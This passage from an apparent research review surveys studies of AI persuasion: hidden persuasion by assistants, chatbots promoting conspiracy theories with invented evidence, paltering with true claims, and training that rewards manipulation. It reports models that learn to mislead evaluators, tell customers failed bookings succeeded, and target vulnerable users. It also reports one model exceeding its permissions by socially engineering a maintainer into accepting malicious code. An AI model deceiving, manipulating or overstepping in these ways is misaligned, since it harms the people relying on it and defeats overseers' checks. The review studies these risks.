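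*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real politics by running experiments around three national elections. More than 5,800 people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. The roughly 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual while adapting its case to their political preferences. Another 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The effects on candidate preference were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later. However, as Nature Asia points out, participants knew that the model would try to persuade them. Unlike most voters, they had also agreed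 to listen.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot mostly for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice input and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences with them. After four weeks of getting used to the new one, 3,160 people were split at random into three groups for eight weeks:

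- 1,422 had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 had an ordinary assistant.
- 632 had an ordinary assistant, then one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, money or taxes, and to work in one or two sentences of argument about UBI. It could do this at most once per conversation, and was not to bring up UBI if there was no natural opening. Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give the assistant a good chance of persuading people, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions.

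The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), or 0.05 of a point on the survey's five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 of a point. If the survey question about a $1,500 monthly payment had been a ballot measure, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by one point, a shift too small to distinguish from zero.

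One reason for the gap is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the hidden-argument group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of that group had seen no mention of it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40% of the group still had not seen UBI mentioned, even though the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

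But rarity explains only part of the weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden arguments moved the opinions of people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. The arguments were also short, with the sentences that named UBI totaling about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Persuasion closely tracked the number of claims in earlier experiments, so one would expect a weak effect here.

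The tenfold difference probably overstates the lasting one. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but many people in the other group had last seen a hidden argument days or weeks before. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how much of each effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect. If the effect of the open conversation faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month, which is still four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

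### Whether hiding the aim weakens persuasion

The more manipulative treatment had the smaller effect. Someone who asks for help with a household budget and receives a sentence against universal basic income does not know that the AI was instructed to include it, so they have no reason to discount it as advocacy. It would be reassuring if this kind of concealment made persuasion less effective.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of concealment, because the hidden arguments were also shorter and less direct, and more time had usually passed before people answered the survey. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups the same slanted replies and tell only one group about the instruction to slant them. The hidden version would probably be more persuasive, because warnings of bias weakened persuasion in the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison.

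A smaller experiment in the same project also suggests that hidden persuasion can work. Before the main treatment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The main difference from the UBI treatment was that everyone had a reason to talk about the subject.

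The main experiment does show that secrecy limits how hard a manipulator can push. Users would soon notice an assistant that raised UBI in every conversation or argued for several paragraphs. Even with the restrained version, people rated the assistant about 0.13 of a point higher than the control group did, on a five-point scale, for trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks. A company that tried this might eventually lose some customers, but the experiment gives little sign that they would leave quickly. Participants had also been told at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users might notice even less.

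A small effect on opinion also does not rule out process harm. The experiment tested only a mild form of manipulation. The assistant was not told to lie, frighten people or make them feel guilty, and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade.

### The case that AI persuasion is missing

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI systems were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, their influence should be visible by now. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending but lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns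 spread, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

The advertising figures are weak evidence about conversation, because people do not converse with an advertisement, even an AI-generated one. The polls cannot rule out much either, because many things move voters in the last weeks of a campaign, and a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide a half-point swing towards the Republicans. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

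Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant here. One of the campaigns that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million voters would produce 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. If each shifted votes as much as the open conversation about UBI did, which is a generous assumption for a contest between parties, the campaign would gain roughly 360 to 710 votes.

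Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. A chatbot costs almost nothing to run, far less than a canvasser's wages, but a campaign must also pay to reach people, which removes much of that advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is still a useful saving for a campaign.

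Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI persuasion somewhere between an average person and an average professional. Linch also describes an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts appear to have been better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's real users. They also lied freely, for instance by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The study did not compare honest posts with dishonest ones, so the lies may not explain the accounts' success. The study did take place outside a laboratory, though among people who had invited counterarguments.

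### Effects that would be hard to see

Small effects could exist without anyone noticing them. Even with 2,566 survey responses and a randomly chosen comparison group, Velez and colleagues only just detected a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. An election has no comparison group, so if a company steered millions of users by this amount, nobody could recognise the effect in the results. Velez and colleagues note that an effect of that size could still matter in a close race.

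The effects of AI persuasion may also show up more in the deception of particular people than in mass opinion. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of the UK government body's own research, mentions state-linked groups that use AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. It also describes one of the institute's own tests, in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do. The model used social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers read messages from strangers as part of their job, so the model did not have to compete for attention, and it needed to persuade only one person.

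The AI Security Institute says that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is. Its evidence on effectiveness comes from dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. One of them, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they think, in experiments with 14,779 people. A conversation of about ten minutes raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the review. The approaches that changed opinions most were not always the ones that changed actions most, so a small shift in opinion does not guarantee a small shift in behaviour. But these participants were also paid volunteers, and the institute acknowledges that its studies do not show how often AI influences people in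 daily life or how well a chatbot holds the attention of someone who isn't paid.

### People who ask for advice

Political persuasion is a hard case for an AI system because most people have not asked for it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a week of late September 2026, only 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share about elections or voting had risen to more than 5% by Election Day. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so requests for advice are concentrated where voters would be least likely to resist a biased answer.

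People may also be less guarded with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, which made arguing with it seem pointless. In this respect, experiments that hide whether the persuader is an AI may underestimate an AI's effect on ordinary users, who normally know.

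Advice about private matters could be even more exposed to manipulation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 233 people making financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. They concluded that AI can manipulate people in such decisions. Someone who asks for this kind of advice raises the subject, is already attentive and provides much of the information a manipulator would need, whereas the AI with the hidden UBI instruction had to wait for all of these.

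People are also likely to bring more of their decisions to AI systems. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, presents long-term studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the hidden arguments had more effect on the assistant's heaviest users, though most differences between groups were too small to be reliable. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, accepts that AI influence is within the human range today but expects that it could soon exceed it. Greater persuasive skill would not by itself make more people reply to a campaign's text messages, but it would matter to everyone who already relies on an assistant.

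The limit on exposure barely applies to an AI mediator. The landlord and the tenant start the conversation themselves, have to discuss the deposit, and cannot leave without giving up on a settlement.

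## Whether persuasive power can be tied to the truth

In the political experiments, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, so lying added little persuasive power when a model could find enough true claims. Most political positions can be supported with many true claims, but a false conclusion has fewer to support it. A truth constraint, meaning an instruction or trained disposition to persuade only with accurate claims, might therefore weaken people who want to mislead more than people who want to inform. This effect would count against premise 4, which holds that safeguards against manipulation also remove the benefit.

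*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether AI's persuasive power can be tied to the truth. Conspiracy theories suit the question because most are false. Of the theories participants named, an automated fact-check rated 91% as false and 2% as true.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

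Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for partly believing and partly doubting it. A model condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants sent four or five messages on average before rating the sentence again.

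Starting with undecided people makes the effects of debunking and promoting theories comparable. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so if the experiments had debunked theories to believers and promoted them to sceptics, any difference in the results could have come partly from the people rather than the arguments. However, the results provide little evidence about people who are already convinced. The experiments had no group without a persuasive conversation, but in earlier studies of this kind, people who chatted with an AI about something else barely changed their beliefs.

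The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost almost all its safeguards through further training, and the second used standard GPT-4o. Both models were instructed to make the most compelling case they could and were allowed to invent evidence. The version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it debunked it. Standard GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, raising belief by 11.9 points, and lowered it by 12.9 when debunking. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant in either experiment. One participant's belief that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the standard model presented fabricated evidence.

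The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion more often persuaded people that the theory might be true, while debunking more often persuaded them to abandon it.

People's opinions of the chatbot would not have protected them. In both experiments, those who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger and more informative than those who heard the case against it did. This may not hold generally, because participants rated the debunking model more highly when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments. Across the four, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

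### No general advantage for the truth

Other experiments have used questions with definite answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered accuracy more when arguing for wrong ones.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5. On the final question, it persuaded people 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% of the time when it argued for the right one, a difference that could be due to chance. Arguing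 for the right answer worked better in some conversations with people who began very confident of their answer. It had no such advantage when the model gave only a one-line hint, so discussion may help expose a weak case.

In one experiment, people learned whether to trust a model only if they were told the right answers. The model tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were confident in, after advising them on four earlier questions. When people were told the answers to those questions, the model succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right about all four and 21% if it had been wrong about all four. Without this feedback, its record made no significant difference, and the model that had always been wrong succeeded 48% of the time. Such feedback is rare in mediation. For example, a tenant who settles a dispute over a deposit will never find out what a court would have awarded.

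These results strengthen premise 2, that people cannot reliably tell helpful influence from manipulation. If listeners do not favour the truth, any advantage the truth has must come from the model or from someone checking the model.

### Adding a truth constraint

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues gave standard GPT-4o the same task but told it to be both accurate and persuasive, and always to use truthful arguments. An AI system with web search scored the accuracy of the checkable claims in all three experiments from 0 to 100. In the table, false claims are those that supported the model's assigned side and scored below 40.

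| Version of GPT-4o | Belief raised when promoting (points) | Belief lowered when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 4.55 | 10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The constraint removed almost two thirds of the misleading effect, while the debunking effect did not change significantly. For standard GPT-4o, the ratio of the debunking effect to the misleading effect was about 1.1 (12.9 / 11.9) without the constraint and about 2.4 (10.98 / 4.55) with it. The published margins of error imply plausible ranges of roughly 0.9 to 1.3 and 1.5 to 4, respectively. Costello and colleagues do not report these ratios, which are this report's own calculations. At these average effects, it would take about 92 debunking conversations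 to offset 100 misleading ones without the constraint, and about 41 with it.

The ratio compares the average effects of single conversations on undecided people. It doesn't account for how many misleading and corrective conversations take place. If misleading ones were three times as common, people would on average end up further from the truth even with the constraint. It also doesn't reflect the absolute size of the effects, so a model that barely moved anyone could have the same ratio as a very persuasive one. The ratio is meaningless for a model that lowers belief when told to raise it.

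The comparison itself also calls for caution because the experiments recruited participants separately, so nobody was randomly assigned to a model with or without the constraint. Participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average, although age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed. The paper's January version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, described all three experiments as preregistered, meaning the researchers had publicly recorded their plans in advance. The July revision explains that the third experiment was not separately preregistered and calls its results exploratory.

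More importantly, the researchers both added a demand for truthfulness and removed the permission to invent evidence. Part of the improvement may come from removing that permission. Few legitimate products would give it in the first place, so adding a truth constraint to one could help less than the table suggests.

### Refusals, reversals and weaker arguments

The constraint worked in two ways. In some conversations, the model never argued for the theory. According to the automated judge from the Attempt to Persuade Eval, the constrained model failed to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to, compared with 3% for the standard model. Often it began by setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, rather than refusing outright. These conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14.4 points on average.

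In the other 85.2%, the model argued for the theory, but with only 64% of standard GPT-4o's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to refusals and reversals, but the split looks more even from their figures. If every constrained conversation had gone as well as the compliant ones, belief would have risen by about 7.8 points. Weaker arguments would then account for the drop from 11.9 to 7.8, and refusals and reversals for the drop from 7.8 to 4.55. This estimate is rough, partly because the model may have refused to promote the least plausible theories, so that the compliant conversations covered easier ones. When the researchers compared similar conversations to allow for this, promotion was still about three points less effective than debunking, though the difference was only just significant.

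The two mechanisms have different weaknesses. A refusal depends on the model recognising that a theory is false, and anyone who can retrain the model can train it not to refuse. Weaker arguments arise because good true evidence is scarce, and retraining cannot create more. But whoever writes the model's instructions can delete the truthfulness constraint and allow false claims again. Costello and colleagues therefore present the constraint as a proof of concept, not as protection against a determined bad actor.

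The constraint weakened the debunking side only a little because it had already been relying mostly on true claims. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found in *Just the Facts* that debunking works because of such claims. In two experiments with 2,193 people, most of them strong believers in the theory they named, the researchers removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. In the first experiment, an ordinary debunking conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Debunking worked about as well when people knew that the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers called the conversation a debate, and when they told the model to inform rather than persuade. The effect clearly weakened only when they forbade the model to use evidence and reasoning, falling to 3.8 points.

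Halving the length of the model's replies did not detectably weaken debunking either, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than six or seven points. On political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was less persuasive when they both shortened its replies and slowed it down. A few relevant facts may be enough to correct a specific false belief, so limiting length may weaken debunking less than it weakens political persuasion.

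### The same instructions, four different models

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four of the most advanced models then available, with their normal safeguards. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Complied | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
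| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused to argue either side in 15.6%. People therefore believed the theory less after these conversations. The other three models both raised and lowered belief more than GPT-4o had. When told to debunk the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3.

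These results fit premise 1, since the newer models were better at both helping and misleading. They also wrote about twice as much as GPT-4o, which may explain part of the gain. But the results count against the idea that a model's capability determines how it uses that capability. GPT-5.2 belonged to the same generation as the others and behaved in the opposite way, which again suggests that propensity depends on the developer's choices. The experiment does not show that GPT-5.2 lacked the latent capacity to promote conspiracy theories, because nobody tried to remove its safeguards. A propagandist could also use one of the other three models.

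The models with the highest rates of false claims were not the most persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, but it raised belief less. The models differ in too many other ways for this to prove much, but it fits the earlier finding that being false does not make a claim more persuasive.

A model's behaviour can also change quickly from one version to the next. In tests published by Kowal and colleagues in February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 each refused 15% to 20% of requests to persuade people of conspiracy theories or to undermine human control. Their immediate successors behaved very differently in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, although the two tests used different prompts and are not directly comparable. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successors.

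Most people use chatbots that nobody has told to mislead them. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. But *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, every model tested gave up accurate answers about the climate when users kept disagreeing. A truth constraint therefore has to withstand pressure from users as well as instructions from whoever deploys the model.

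### Correcting false beliefs, and sharing them

For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard the case for a theory also received a correction. The researchers told them that the AI had probably misled them, and a new chatbot with the full transcript rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below where it had started. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had reached 99% finished at 10%.

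The correction might have lowered belief only because the second chatbot was another debunker. In the fourth experiment, people who had already heard the case against the theory also received a correction, and it left the effect of the debunking intact, so the method did not undermine accurate persuasion. But the conditions were ideal, because the correction came within minutes from a system that had access to exactly what the first chatbot had said and the instructions it had followed. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get a correction like this.

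In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2. Promotion raised the share who would post in favour by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. When the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as far as promotion did.

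Promotion and debunking moved belief by similar amounts, so differences in belief don't explain this gap. Debunking changed what people would post even when it had not lowered their belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they repeat in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. The posts were imaginary, so the effect on real ones could be different.

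If the pattern holds, false beliefs that AI creates may spread less than its effects on private belief suggest. But this does little to protect people making private decisions. For example, a tenant who has a false belief about the strength of a legal claim can sign a settlement without repeating that belief to anyone.

### Misleading people with true claims

Even with the truth constraint, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.55 points, although only about one in 17 of its claims was false. Costello and colleagues think it paltered by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side to imply something false. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion the claims support. The mediator who tells the tenant only about the delays and costs of court passes a test of local truth but fails a test of global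 truth.

Paltering did not depend on the constraint. In the quarter of misleading conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. In the second and third, this was about as much as in the average conversation. Conversations made up mostly of true claims can therefore lead people to believe a theory that is probably false. The comparison cannot show that accuracy makes no difference, because the model's claims may have been more accurate when a theory had more true evidence in its favour.

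The 11.5 and 5.1 figures both come from mostly accurate conversations, but only the second group of conversations took place under the truth constraint. Telling the model to argue truthfully may have changed how it used true claims as well as how many it made, for instance by leading it to mention the official explanation or admit that the evidence was thin. This is only a possibility, because each group contained fewer than 100 conversations.

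Researchers need separate measures for paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes testing for indifference to the truth by comparing the probability a model assigns to a statement being true with whether the model asserts it. A model that palters could pass this test, since it may assert only statements to which it assigns a high probability. The paper therefore lists paltering as a separate category, alongside empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims.

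Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, isolated this behaviour by giving models a fixed set of facts. In each of 160 scenarios, the model received three facts for a decision and three against it, and wrote a short summary for someone about to decide. One version of the instructions was neutral, and the other gave the model a job and a goal, such as increasing enrolment in a health insurance plan, without telling it to mislead anyone.

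When given a goal, the 12 models still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% under neutral instructions. But all 12 worded the facts in a way that favoured the goal, and 11 moved favourable facts significantly closer to the beginning. In one summary, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a plan that covered out-of-network care only in emergencies became an "emergency safety net".

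Two annotators noticed some of this distortion when they could see all six facts. They compared pairs of summaries without knowing which one had a goal behind it. Among the pairs with the highest distortion scores, they said 56% of the time that the summary with a goal gave a more favourable impression than the evidence justified, compared with 14% among the pairs with the lowest scores. Someone making a real decision usually sees only the summary, so they can't check it against the facts in this way.

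Distortion did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Llama model distorted less than the smaller one, but among Qwen models without step-by-step reasoning, distortion rose slightly with size. The two GPT-5.4 models had the lowest overall scores, and the smaller one distorted less. As with refusals, capability alone does not seem to determine how a model behaves.

### Whether a rule could cover the overall impression

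A rule about overall impressions can help. Giannouris and colleagues instructed two small models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any benefit, cost or risk. The instruction cut the bias in wording by about 65% in one model and 63% in the other, even though both still had their institutional goals. Some bias remained, but a developer could combine the instruction with training or checks on the finished text.

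This worked partly because the researchers had already decided which six facts mattered. In an open conversation, someone still has to make that decision. A chatbot that discusses chemtrails cannot mention everything known about aircraft exhaust, and a complaint that it left something out could be a fair objection or an attempt to give a weak theory equal time. Checking the overall impression a chatbot gives is therefore harder than checking a single claim, because it also requires deciding what else the listener should have heard.

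One possible test for misleading omissions is to have a second system supply the most relevant missing facts after a conversation, without correcting any errors. Researchers could then measure how far the listener's belief moved. A large shift would suggest that the first conversation had misled the listener by omission. The corrections that Costello and colleagues gave came close to this, but they targeted false claims. The test would depend on someone choosing the missing facts fairly, and a persuasive second system could itself create a false impression.

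The rule also has to fit the speaker's role. Requiring balance would make open advocacy impossible, and people can allow for an open advocate's bias, as the judge did with the prosecutor's. The requirement is much more reasonable for a system that presents itself as a neutral adviser or mediator. In a small dispute, there may also be few enough documents for someone to list the facts that matter. Somewhat encouragingly, most models showed almost no distortion in the legal scenarios that Giannouris and colleagues used, perhaps because legal writing has stronger norms of caution.

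### Questions without a settled answer

A truth constraint favours accurate beliefs only on questions that have a factual answer. Costello and colleagues left moral and political judgements out of their fact-check because these can't be scored for accuracy. If two models argue for and against universal basic income, a truth constraint stops both from inventing trial results but favours neither conclusion. The corrective-to-misleading ratio has no meaning in this case, because neither direction counts as a correction. A model could still use accurate claims to move many people towards whichever side its owner preferred.

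Requiring a model to be truthful can still improve discussions about values. People who disagree about values often also disagree about facts, such as what a policy costs or who receives the money, and a truthful model would give both sides the correct facts. A broader constraint could require the model to say when it is offering a judgement and to be honest about how far informed people disagree. This would stop it from presenting a preference as an established fact, but not from making one set of values sound more attractive.

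Stricter rules have their own risks. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of honesty in AI systems, points out that any mechanism for deciding what is true will make mistakes, because nobody has full knowledge of the truth. A government or company could capture the mechanism and use it for propaganda or censorship, or the mechanism could entrench current opinion and make errors harder to discover. The proposal therefore aims to prevent egregious untruths rather than to make AI systems agree, and would let them suggest unconventional theories as long as they did so truthfully. One theory that participants discussed was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A model that treated every challenge to the official account as false would enforce the consensus whether or not it was true.

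The deposit dispute contains all of these kinds of question. The mediator can check the law on cleaning charges and the contents of the inventory. It probably cannot establish how dirty the carpet was on the day the tenant left, so to be honest it should say that the evidence is unclear. Whether £150 is a fair charge is partly a matter of judgement, and on that part a truth constraint would not stop the mediator from pressing for any figure.

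## Whether training rewards manipulation, and how to change that

In the deposit dispute, a mediator that said only true things could still press for any figure as fair. What its developers had rewarded in training would largely determine how hard it pressed and by what means. Premise 3 of the argument for the tradeoff, that training rewards influence regardless of how it is achieved, is true of some common training methods, but developers could use others.

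### How a score comes to favour manipulation

Post-training makes high-scoring replies more likely, and the score can come from how people react to them. The reaction might be a thumbs-up (approval), another half-hour of conversation (engagement), or a changed opinion or a purchase (successful persuasion). Because the score doesn't reflect why the person reacted that way, an explanation that helped them can score the same as a compliment that pleased them.

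Suppose a tenant asks an AI adviser whether to accept a landlord's offer to return £400 of a £900 deposit, and the model is equally likely to give either of two replies. The first says that a court claim could take months, but that the landlord would have to prove the damage. The second mentions only the delay and praises the tenant for being sensible. Neither reply contains a false statement, so a fact-checker wouldn't lower either score. But suppose 60% of tenants give the first reply a thumbs-up and 80% give one to the second, which is more pleasant to read and makes the decision feel easy.

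If the developer trains the model to imitate the replies that earned a thumbs-up, 100 conversations supply 30 examples of the first reply and 40 of the second. The second reply's share rises from 50% to 57%. Each further round multiplies its odds by 4/3, so after ten rounds the model gives it about 95% of the time. The model learns to hide the landlord's burden of proof even though nobody decided that it should. A penalty for false statements would not have helped, because neither reply contains one.

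The result depends on what tenants like. If they rated the advice a month later, after finding out what a court would have awarded, the first reply might score higher.

Developers do train on reactions like these. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and cites a 2025 OpenAI disclosure about the resulting risk of sycophancy. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, so the choice of reward matters more than it used to.

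### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a model on approval. One small model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge whether the answers were correct, and 10 students who knew the programming language to judge the programs. Both groups judged output from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

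| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers and programs were correct. On the questions, the trained model had learned to choose or invent evidence that people found convincing, and to argue consistently for wrong answers where it had previously contradicted itself. On the programs, it had learned to write tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

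Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the output was actually correct. These models were correct more often, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, and a better reward improved both honesty and ability. That counts against the tradeoff, but only for questions where somebody knows the right answer. In this study, several readers with no time limit had already established the right answers.

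A method that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance at identifying the bad code that RLHF had produced by accident, although it had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

### Targeting the people who reward it

The conversations that paid raters judge usually contain little about the raters themselves, so a model can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. Users, by contrast, rate conversations in which they have described their own worries and beliefs. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model could learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It simulated the users with other models, partly because experimenting on real users would have raised ethical problems.

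Researchers took a version of Llama that its developer had already trained to be safe and trained it further on user feedback. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging people to take drugs or commit violence if they would approve. As a booking assistant, it learned to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded.

In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else proper advice. This pattern earns the most approval because each group gets the response it rewards. It is also hard to notice, because the model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

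Neither of two remedies reliably prevented the harmful behaviour. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others the trained model learned a subtler way to get the same reward. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

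The experiment shows that a model can learn to give this kind of encouragement even if few users reward it. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do so.

### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Both of those studies used small models that are now old. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained somewhat newer models, also small, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. They instructed each model to stay truthful and used another model to judge whether it did.

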